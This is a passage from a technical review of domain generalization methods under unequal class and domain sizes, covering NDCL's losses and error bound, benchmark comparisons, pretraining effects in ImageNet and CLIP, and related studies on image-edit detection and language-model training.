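A change in class proportions also moves the best boundary between classes, even when no feature is spurious. In another example from Cao and colleagues, two classes follow bell curves centred at −1 and +1 in every domain. The class at +1 makes up 90% of the source and 10% of the target, so the best boundary is at about −1.1 for the source and +1.1 for the target. The source's best boundary classifies 93% of source examples correctly but 51% of target examples, while a boundary at zero classifies 84% correctly in both.

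### Earlier methods for the combined problem

BoDA (Yang et al., 2022) averages the features of each domain-class group, such as photographed houses or sketched horses. During training, it pulls each image's features towards the averages for the same class in other domains and pushes them away from the averages for other classes. Sketched houses therefore move towards photographed houses rather than towards photographs in general, which avoids the mismatch in the hospital example.

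BoDA also adjusts these distances for the sizes of the groups. It multiplies the distance from an image in domain $d$ and class $c$ to the average of another group by

$$\left(\frac{N_{d',c'}}{N_{d,c}}\right)^{\nu}$$

where $N_{d,c}$ is the size of the image's own group, $N_{d',c'}$ is the size of the other group, and $\nu$ controls how much size matters. PACS has 280 photographed houses and 80 sketched ones. If $\nu$ is 1, the distance from a sketched house to the average photographed house counts 3.5 times, and the distance in the other direction counts 0.29 times. Small groups thus move towards large ones more than the reverse. This is sensible because an average of 280 images is more reliable than an average of 80.

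TALLY, also from 2022, separates the features that describe an object from those that describe the domain, then creates new training examples by combining the object features of one image with the domain features of another. For example, a sketched house and a photographed dog can produce the features of a photographed house. This can supply pairings of class and domain that the training data lacks, but only if the network separates object from domain correctly, which is hard to learn when a class appears almost entirely in one domain.

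The GINIDG method of Xia, Jing and Ding generates examples for scarce domains and classes as well. It also trains the network adversarially to produce features that do not reveal the domain, so it may suffer from the mismatch in the hospital example.

SAMALTDG (2024) changes the optimization instead of the data. It looks for a flat minimum, meaning parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss $L$ low even after a small change $\epsilon$:

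$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le r}\;L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here $r$ limits the size of the change. SAMALTDG also increases the gradients of images that the model classifies with low confidence, because many of these are likely to come from rare classes.

More recent methods use contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing each image with others of its class, called positives, and with images of other classes, called negatives. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability-Guided Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Domain Generalization* that domain generalization methods often use it to learn features that stay the same across domains. Cao and colleagues' 2026 method, negative-dominant contrastive learning (NDCL), shifts the emphasis from pulling positives together to pushing negatives apart.

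### The error bound behind NDCL

Cao and colleagues motivate the method with their upper bound on the target error $\epsilon_T$, which in full is

$$\epsilon_T\le\sum_i\pi_i\epsilon_i+\ell_{\max}\Pr[\gamma\le\delta]+\zeta_{\text{in}}+\zeta_{\text{out}}+\eta_{\text{in}}+\eta_{\text{out}}+\lambda$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\sum_i\pi_i\epsilon_i$ | Error in the source domains, weighted by the mixture of sources most like the target |
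| $\ell_{\max}\Pr[\gamma\le\delta]$ | Largest possible loss, times the share of source images with a margin of $\delta$ or less |
| $\zeta_{\text{in}}$ | Largest difference in inputs between any two source domains |
| $\zeta_{\text{out}}$ | Difference in inputs between the target and the closest mixture of sources |
| $\eta_{\text{in}}$, $\eta_{\text{out}}$ | The same two differences for the probability of each class given the input |
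| $\lambda$ | Lowest combined error that one model could achieve on the sources and the target |

The margin $\gamma$ is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. Older bounds compare only the inputs, so the $\eta$ terms are the important addition when class proportions differ. For example, two hospitals can have similar scans but differ in how likely a given scan is to show pneumonia.

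The margin term gives much weaker support to the method. To derive it, Cao and colleagues split the source error into one part from small-margin images and another from large-margin images. They bound the small-margin part by $\ell_{\max}\Pr[\gamma\le\delta]$, then replace the large-margin part with the entire source error. This only adds a nonnegative term to the previous bound, which was already valid, so the proof does not show that larger margins reduce the target error.

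They also offer experimental support. Across six methods and two of their settings on OfficeHome, target accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the average margin and −0.93 with the share of images whose margin was zero or less. An image with a negative margin is misclassified, so that share is essentially the error rate, and a strong correlation with accuracy is almost guaranteed. The correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and differences in predictions across domains is more informative, but it comes from only 12 points, and more accurate models tend to give more consistent predictions anyway.

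### Three losses

NDCL adds together three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{ce}}+\alpha L_{\text{con}}+\beta L_{\text{const}}$$

The classification loss $L_{\text{ce}}$ gives more weight to difficult images. Within each class, an image's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell=-\log p$ is its ordinary loss and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. The weight is therefore proportional to $1/p$, so an image with $p=10\%$ gets nine times the weight of one with $p=90\%$. This makes the method sensitive to wrong labels. If a class has nine images at 90% and one mislabelled image at 1%, the mislabelled image gets 91% of the class's weight.

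The consistency loss $L_{\text{const}}$ averages the model's predictions for each class in each domain and brings each class's averages closer across domains. If photographed horses get an average probability of 80% for "horse" and sketched horses get 50%, training reduces the gap. Like BoDA, it compares horses with horses, so differences in class proportions do not distort the comparison. But the averages come from small batches. If a class makes up one in 200 of a domain's images, about 85% of batches with 32 images from that domain will contain no images of that class.

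The contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ pushes the classes apart. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the model's predictions for images $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss for image $i$ is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{p}(1-s_{ip})}{\sum_{n}(1-s_{in})}\right)$$

where $p$ runs over the positives and $n$ over the negatives. The usual contrastive loss has the similarities to the negatives on top and the similarities to the positives underneath:

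$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{n}s_{in}}{\sum_{p}s_{ip}}\right)$$

A rare class has few positives but many negatives, because every image from another class is a negative. In a batch of 96 images with four houses, each house has three positives and 92 negatives. The usual loss depends heavily on those three positives, so if their similarity to the house is close to zero, the denominator also gets close to zero and the gradient becomes huge. The NDCL denominator is much more stable because it sums over the 92 negatives.

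The table shows how strongly each loss acts on one comparison image, using invented similarities. Positives have a similarity of 0.5 throughout. Negatives have a similarity of 0.2 when the classes are well separated and 0.95 when other classes are very close to the image. The rare class has four images in the batch and the common class has 40.

| Image | Usual loss: pull towards each positive | NDCL: push away from each negative |
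|---|---|---|
| Rare class, separated | 0.62 | 0.0003 |
| Rare class, crowded | 0.66 | 0.053 |
| Common class, separated | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Common class, crowded | 0.038 | 0.31 |

With NDCL, crowding makes the push about 200 times as strong for the rare class and 46 times as strong for the common one. This supports the claim that the loss responds when a large class is about to absorb a small one. But an image from the common class still gets a stronger push than an equally crowded image from the rare class. This part of the loss helps a rare class only to the extent that its images are crowded more often.

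NDCL also generates extra negatives, and more of them for rarer classes. To make 100 negatives for the class "house", for example, it might take the ten houses that the model is least confident are houses and the ten images of other classes that the model is most likely to mistake for houses. It then blends each of the ten houses with each of the ten other images.

Cao and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured accuracy on OfficeHome in their two harsher settings, TotalHeavyTail and Duality. In TotalHeavyTail, the same classes are rare in every domain. In Duality, the rare classes differ between domains and one domain dominates.

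| Version | TotalHeavyTail, all | TotalHeavyTail, rare | Duality, all | Duality, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.1 | 25.4 | 52.3 | 42.9 |
| NDCL without contrastive loss | 46.1 | 25.6 | 51.7 | 42.7 |
| NDCL without weights for difficult images | 47.1 | 26.8 | 54.3 | 45.0 |
| NDCL without consistency loss | 47.9 | 27.4 | 53.4 | 43.8 |
| NDCL without generated negatives | 48.6 | 27.9 | 54.5 | 45.3 |
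| Full NDCL | 49.0 | 30.5 | 55.7 | 47.6 |

The gain over ordinary training disappears without the contrastive loss, and about half of the gain on rare classes is lost without the generated negatives. The consistency loss matters more under Duality, as expected when class proportions differ between domains.

It is less certain that the emphasis on negatives explains the gain. Cao and colleagues also tried SupCon, a standard contrastive loss that averages the logarithms for the individual positives. Making SupCon negative-dominant raised average accuracy from 47.3% to 48.0% under TotalHeavyTail, but only from 53.1% to 53.2% under Duality. Switching to the NDCL formula, which takes the logarithm after averaging, raised it further, to 49.0% and 55.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the form of the loss. They did not report a comparison between NDCL and the usual loss in the same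 form, which would be a fairer test of the emphasis on negatives.

### How 24 methods compared

Cao and colleagues compared NDCL with 23 other methods, all using ResNet-50 and equal sampling from the source domains. The table gives average accuracy in percent for ten of the 24. DANN trains the network so that a second classifier can't identify the domain, and PGrad tries to find update directions that work for all the source domains. Balanced softmax and class reweighting correct for unequal class sizes.

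| Method | GINIDG setting, PACS | GINIDG setting, VLCS | TotalHeavyTail, PACS | TotalHeavyTail, VLCS | TotalHeavyTail, OfficeHome | Duality, PACS | Duality, VLCS | Duality, OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.2 | 74.4 | 69.6 | 73.6 | 46.1 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 52.3 |
| GroupDRO | 79.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 46.0 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 51.7 |
| DANN | 82.8 | 76.7 | 73.9 | 72.4 | 44.2 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 51.8 |
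| PGrad | 84.3 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 48.0 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| Balanced softmax | 83.2 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 74.7 | 48.6 | 67.6 | 50.3 | 52.8 |
| Class reweighting | 82.1 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 47.1 | 65.7 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| BoDA | 82.1 | 76.3 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 44.9 | 64.5 | 58.2 | 53.5 |
| GINIDG method | 81.1 | 74.3 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 44.9 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 50.2 |
| SAMALTDG | 82.4 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 46.1 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 51.7 |
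| NDCL | 85.7 | 78.0 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 49.0 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 55.7 |

NDCL has the highest average in all eight columns, but its lead over PGrad is small in some of them. Under Duality, NDCL leads by 0.5 points on PACS and 0.3 on OfficeHome, about the size of the margins of error. It leads by 5.9 points on VLCS, but PGrad's margin of error there is 4.3.

A few targets also account for much of NDCL's lead over ordinary training. On VLCS under Duality, NDCL was 6.7 points ahead on average. About three quarters of that lead came from Caltech, where NDCL scored 94.0% and ordinary training scored 74.2% ± 11.2. On PACS under Duality, the largest gain was on sketches, from 55.5% to 65.3%, while both methods scored 86.8% on photographs.

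Balanced softmax shows why class-balancing methods do well under TotalHeavyTail. If class $k$ has $n_k$ training images and the network gives it the score $z_k$, balanced softmax calculates the training probability as

$$p_k=\frac{n_k e^{z_k}}{\sum_j n_j e^{z_j}}$$

During training, balanced softmax adds more to the scores of common classes, so the network can fit the data without giving those classes higher scores itself. At test time the program uses the network's scores without this adjustment. Under TotalHeavyTail the same classes are common in every domain, so one adjustment per class suits all domains. Compared with ordinary training, balanced softmax raised accuracy on rare classes from 50.8% to 62.1% on VLCS and from 71.2% to 80.8% on PACS. It lowered accuracy on common classes from 79.2% to 74.4% on VLCS and from 87.4% to 77.9% on PACS.

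Under Duality, a single correction for each class is no longer enough. In the hospital example, pneumonia outnumbers enlarged hearts 3.3 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 in hospital A, but enlarged hearts outnumber pneumonia 9 to 1 in hospital B. A correction based on the overall ratio is too small for A and goes in the wrong direction for B. The classes are also closer in size overall, so class balancing can help less.

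Cao and colleagues argue that ordinary domain generalization methods become competitive under Duality because differences between domains matter more there. Their results support this for only a few methods. The table shows how often each kind of method had a higher average than ordinary training across the three datasets.

| Kind of method | TotalHeavyTail | Duality |
|---|---|---|
| Class balancing (4 methods) | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
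| Domain generalization (15 methods) | 23 of 45 | 19 of 45 |
| Earlier methods for both problems (3 methods) | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Class-balancing methods clearly lose their advantage under Duality, but domain generalization methods as a group do not gain one. Ten of the 15 domain generalization methods beat ordinary training on OfficeHome, five on VLCS, and four on PACS. Many of these differences are within the margins of error, so the counts are only a rough guide.

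DANN's results also complicate the hospital argument. Under Duality, DANN came second on VLCS, 6.0 points ahead of ordinary training, and was 0.4 points ahead on PACS. The argument implies that DANN should do badly when class proportions differ most, because it makes the domains' features look alike. But the 40% minimum error applies only when the features match exactly, and a mild penalty may remove some differences in style without mixing up the classes.

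Making domains similar doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On OfficeHome, BoDA had the smallest distance between domains of the nine methods Cao and colleagues measured, but under TotalHeavyTail it was 1.2 points less accurate than ordinary training. It was more accurate on common classes (77.5% against 74.9%) but less accurate on rare ones (22.0% against 25.4%), which fits Cao and colleagues' criticism that BoDA remains biased towards common classes.

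The three earlier methods were designed for this problem, so their weak results are surprising. Cao and colleagues suggest that choosing settings at random makes complicated methods harder to optimize. BoDA has seven settings to tune, and ten random combinations would cover only a small part of the possibilities. But GINIDG has only one such setting and did worse, beating ordinary training in just one of the eight columns, so the number of settings cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is good evidence of how these methods perform under one shared tuning procedure, but weaker evidence of what they can achieve with careful tuning.

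NDCL needs a moderate amount of computation. A training step on PACS took 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.27 for BoDA, 0.60 for PGrad and 0.61 for GINIDG. Without the generated negatives, an NDCL step took 0.26 seconds.

### Are the differences in rank significant?

Cao and colleagues also ranked all 24 methods in each test case and averaged the ranks. NDCL had an average rank of 4.80, PGrad 7.80 and ordinary training 12.96. Cao and colleagues treat a gap of more than 3.71 as statistically significant, so NDCL is significantly better than every method except PGrad.

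The threshold is probably too low. The usual formula for it is

$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of test cases, and $q$ is about 3.64 for 24 methods. A threshold of 3.71 implies 96 cases, but the three settings have only 32 targets in total: eight in the GINIDG setting and 12 in each of the others. The test presumably counted each target three times, perhaps once for each class group (common, medium and rare) or once for each trial. Results for the same target are not independent. With 32 cases, the threshold would be 6.4. NDCL would still be significantly better than ordinary training, with a gap of 8.2, but perhaps not better than the strongest methods in the large middle group, whose ranks start at about 11.

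### Accuracy and reliance on shortcuts

The comparison of 24 methods measures accuracy, margins and distances between features, but not reliance on a spurious feature, because no test changes a background, colour or style while keeping the object the same. The evidence for TALLY, the GINIDG method and SAMALTDG also consists mainly of accuracy. Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring this reliance with their digit experiment, because features that split by collection are a sign of a shortcut, but they did not measure how many predictions depended on that shortcut.

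One result under Duality looks like the effect of a shortcut. When LabelMe was the target, NDCL reached 69.6% on rare classes but only 3.0% on common ones. DANN did best on the common classes, at 9.0%. A network could produce this pattern if it learned to expect a common class only in the domain that supplied most of that class's images. But the two groups contain different classes, and the common ones may be harder to recognize in LabelMe. Testing the same classes with balanced training data would separate these explanations.

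NDCL also improved accuracy on new images from the smallest source domain. Under Duality, it beat ordinary training in all 12 tests, by an average of 3.6 points. The gain was 7.3 points on VLCS with PASCAL VOC as the target, where ordinary training was weakest, but NDCL still reached only 41.0%. Small domains therefore seem to benefit, but the gains could still come from a shortcut, which can also raise accuracy on a source domain. In hospital B, a model that always answered "enlarged heart" would be right for 90% of new scans. Only a separate score for that hospital's pneumonia patients would reveal the failure.

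## Does the problem persist beyond PACS and VLCS?

PACS and VLCS are too small to train a large image network from scratch, so researchers usually start with one pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining complicates any claim about unequal domains because ImageNet has a dominant domain of its own. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) built a classifier to separate natural images, mostly photographs, from "renditions" such as drawings and paintings. It labelled 89% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images as natural and about 1% as renditions. StableNet's 5:1:1 versions of PACS have only a few thousand images. If pretraining images count as training data, photographs are the dominant domain in every PACS experiment that starts from ImageNet, whatever ratio the researchers chose.

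### What the network knew beforehand

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described and tested this concern in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the source domains twice, once updating only the last layer and once updating the whole network. If the network learns most of what it needs from the source domains, updating the whole network should work much better. The table gives percent accuracy on each PACS target and the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how different the target's images look from ImageNet's.

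| Target | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 104 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Art painting | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Cartoon | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| Sketch | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

The source domains matter a lot for sketches but very little for photographs. On VLCS, where every domain is photographs, updating only the last layer was better for PASCAL VOC (77.2% against 73.5%), about equal for Caltech and SUN, and worse only for LabelMe.

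This may explain why, in StableNet's 5:1:1 tests on PACS, pooled training lost the least accuracy when photographs were the target. Before it saw any sketches, the network could probably already classify photographs well, so the mix of source domains had little effect on its accuracy on them.

Pretraining can also change which method looks best. Yu and colleagues re-ranked ten methods using networks pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. RSC, which hides the strongest features during training, rose from seventh to second. On PACS it went from 0.3 points behind pooled training to 1.8 ahead, though its margin of error was 1.9. Fishr fell from third to eighth. The new ranking was also closer to the ranking from networks trained from scratch (a rank correlation of 0.58, up from 0.26), but ten methods are few for such a comparison.

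StableNet was not among the ten, so its lead on PACS and VLCS could depend partly on how well it preserves what the network learned from ImageNet. This can't explain its lead on NICO, because those networks started from random parameters.

### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. They classify a picture by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so CLIP can classify PACS images without training on any of them. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared this approach, called zero-shot classification, with further training on the source domains. The datasets they tested include TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera sites.

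| CLIP model | PACS | VLCS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 97.0 | 82.4 | 33.2 |
| Pooled training on the source domains | 85.2 | 77.9 | 39.0 |
| Best domain generalization result | 97.2 | 83.4 | 58.5 |
| Training that included the target domain | 97.2 | 87.9 | 92.4 |

Pooled training made CLIP 11.8 points worse on PACS, probably because the network lost useful features. A developer with CLIP and a 5:1:1 version of PACS would likely get better results by ignoring the training images than by pooling them. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls PACS and VLCS "near-saturated". Part of the remaining error on VLCS comes from wrong labels. Teterwak and colleagues set aside the 12% of VLCS images whose features matched their labels worst, after finding many wrong labels among them. The model trained on the target domain scored 87.9% on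 all the images but more than 92% on each of the two remaining groups.

The web contains plenty of sketches and cartoons, so high zero-shot scores don't show that CLIP can handle an unseen style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that a 200-million-image web collection was 61% natural images and 14% renditions, such as sketches and cartoons, a ratio of about 4.4 to 1, with the rest ambiguous. They also trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images. Training on only natural images gave 17.8% accuracy on renditions. Replacing 16 million of those images with renditions raised this to 42.1% and lowered accuracy on natural images by only 1.1 points.

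They also varied the ratio between the two domains while keeping the total fixed, a kind of control that StableNet's tests lack. They report the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the text, but between 1:1 and 3:1 in a figure caption. Both ranges include equal amounts. But a large domain can also help a small one. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. These tests measure accuracy on domains in the training data, so they don't settle which ratio is best for a third, unseen style.

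Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, made CLIP forget styles it had learned. They trained it until a classifier could no longer distinguish its features for DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, from its features for random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches was then 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a version with the same extra training but no forgetting. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets fell by 4.2 points, so the procedure removed more than the chosen styles.

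*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest sign of a style shortcut in CLIP. The researchers trained CLIP models on photographs and several other styles, then tested them on sketches of classes that were never sketched in the training data. Accuracy was 30.1% when the training data contained no sketches, but 28.1% when it contained sketches of other classes that were also possible answers in the test. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to expect one of those classes whenever they were shown a sketch. To check, they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

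As in StableNet's unbalanced and flexible setting, the shortcut comes from the pairing of style and class, not from the sizes of the domains. But the replacement sketches came from a different collection, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gain.

### How much CLIP relies on backgrounds

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP classifies 74.5% of Waterbirds images correctly overall, but only 51.3% in its worst group. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, does no better in its worst group (50.9%). Neither model was trained on Waterbirds, so any reliance on the background must come from pretraining.

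Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP's features for a scene are close to the sum of its features for the object and for the background. They therefore paste one object onto many backgrounds, average the resulting features, and train the network to produce that average whatever the background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90%, even when the classifier's own training data had no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, the examples that reweighting relies on. The pasted birds and scenes came from the same collections as those in Waterbirds, which probably made the task easier.

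Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, measured CLIP's reliance on backgrounds in two ways, with very different results. First, they used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of setting. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no change for some classes and falls of more than 50 points for others. Second, they blocked CLIP's access to one region of an image at a time to find which regions its predictions depended on. By this measure, the background caused only 9.1% of its errors on ordinary ImageNet images, while confusion between similar classes, such as two kinds of ape, caused 46.6%.

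The two results are compatible. On ordinary images the background usually matches the class, so a model that relies on the background is usually right, and counting its errors misses most of that reliance. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel, a bird that CLIP identified from the surrounding water. The editing model may also have altered some of the objects, which would exaggerate the first result.

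These studies show that CLIP relies on shortcuts, but none of them made one domain of PACS or VLCS dominant, so they don't show that unequal source domains make the shortcuts worse.

### Camera sites, hospitals and satellite images

Real-world data is not collected to make domains equal. The WILDS benchmarks are built from such data, and their datasets vary widely in how many domains they have. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) lists 323 domains for iWildCam (camera traps), 80 for FMoW (satellite images) and five for Camelyon17 (tissue images from hospitals).

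They argue that the number of domains limits what any method can achieve, however much data each domain supplies. In their worst-case setting, the error above the best possible is at least

$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\;\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right)$$

where $E$ is the number of training domains, $m$ the number of distinct inputs, $h$ a measure of how consistently the domains agree on the right label, and $c$ a constant. When the domains agree only weakly, the square root applies, and halving the error takes four times as many domains.

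The experiments used red and green digits. In each training domain, the colour agreed with the label at a random rate between 0 and 100%. In the test domain it agreed half the time, so colour was useless. The digit itself indicated the right label 75% of the time. Pooled training reached 67.0% accuracy with four domains, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the worst domain, was within 0.3 points of pooled training at every number of domains.

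The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the effect of unequal domain sizes. With $E$ equal domains, the colour's average agreement typically differs from 50% by about $29/\sqrt{E}$ points, which is 14 points for four domains and 2 for 192. If the domains are unequal, $E$ becomes an effective number of domains, given by the formula for effective sample size with the domain sizes as weights. Three domains at 5:1:1 count as 1.8, and the typical difference rises from 17 points to 21. Inequality should therefore matter most when there are few domains. Five hospitals leave at most four for training. If one of the four had five times as many images as each of the others, the effective number would be 2.3. If ten of 323 camera sites supplied half the photographs and the other sites shared the rest equally, it would still be about 39. This estimate assumes that the misleading associations vary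 independently from site to site.

New camera sites remain hard even for strong pretrained models. On TerraIncognita, the best method that Teterwak and colleagues tested scored 58.5% at unseen sites, 34 points below a model trained on pictures from those sites. On PACS there was no such gap. Camera traps often photograph the same animal several times in a row, so near-identical pictures may have appeared in both the training and test data of the model trained on those sites and inflated its score. Neither this comparison nor the digit experiments varied how much data each domain had, so they support the claim that models do worse on unseen domains but don't show that a dominant training domain is the cause.

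### Detecting edited images

*Simple Domain Generalization for Strong Pixel-Level Image Tampering Detection in Modern VLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing dominance. Its task is to find which parts of a photograph an AI image generator has changed. Each generator is a domain, and the goal is to detect edits by generators missing from the training data. The main training set has 70,000 images edited by Qwen-Image and 3,000 edited by Gemini-2.5, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The test covers four other generators.

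The training recipe's "balanced" sampling puts equal numbers of real and edited images in each batch, but does not balance the generators. The recipe instead handles the small domain by training first on Qwen-Image alone and adding the Gemini images later.

The researchers varied the number of Qwen-Image pictures while keeping the 3,000 Gemini pictures. Pixel F1 measures how well the areas the detector marks match the edited areas.

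| Qwen-Image pictures | Gemini share of edited pictures | Accuracy, unseen generators | Pixel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 9.1% | 65.0 | 27.2 |
| 70,000 | 4.1% | 79.6 | 33.4 |
| 150,000 | 2.0% | 64.9 | 24.6 |
| 380,000 | 0.8% | 63.4 | 26.7 |

Using more than 70,000 pictures from Qwen-Image, the dominant generator, made the detector worse. The researchers suggest that Gemini pictures became too small a part of each batch. This is plausible because training always lasted 2,500 steps, so extra Qwen-Image pictures would displace Gemini pictures instead of adding to them. But the detector also did much worse with 30,000 Qwen-Image pictures, when the Gemini share was highest, so the share cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also chose the second generator and the 70,000 figure by accuracy on the supposedly unseen generators, so the 79.6% is optimistic.

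The evidence for balanced sampling is limited. In an ablation on about a tenth of the data, the detector caught 66.3% of edited images at a ratio of one real image to one edited image, compared with 53.5% at 2:1 and 49.0% at 1:2. This measure of accuracy does not count false alarms. Every version tested used a fixed ratio. For ordinary random sampling, the paper shows that the gradients fluctuated more but gives no accuracy.

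Which generator dominates seems to matter more than any of these choices. Detectors were trained on a single generator, with the same training budget, and tested on the other five. They averaged 60.7% when trained on Qwen-Image and between 11.9% and 28.3% when trained on any other generator. StableNet's tests could not reveal such a difference because they used only one dominant domain per target.

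### A case from language models

Unequal domains also affect language models that learn by trial and error. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 4,000 questions, three quarters of them from one domain such as mathematics. DISCO multiplies the reward for a correct answer by $\log(1+1/p_d)$, where $p_d$ is the domain's share of the questions, and gives harder questions more weight. A domain with 8.3% of the questions gets about three times the weight of one with 75%, which only partly offsets the ninefold difference in size. DISCO raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, but by no more than 1.7 on the other five models. In an ablation on three of those five, the domain weights alone changed accuracy by −0.3 to +0.7 points. The test questions came from the same kinds of task as the training questions, and the main experiments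 did not test whether the models relied on a spurious feature.
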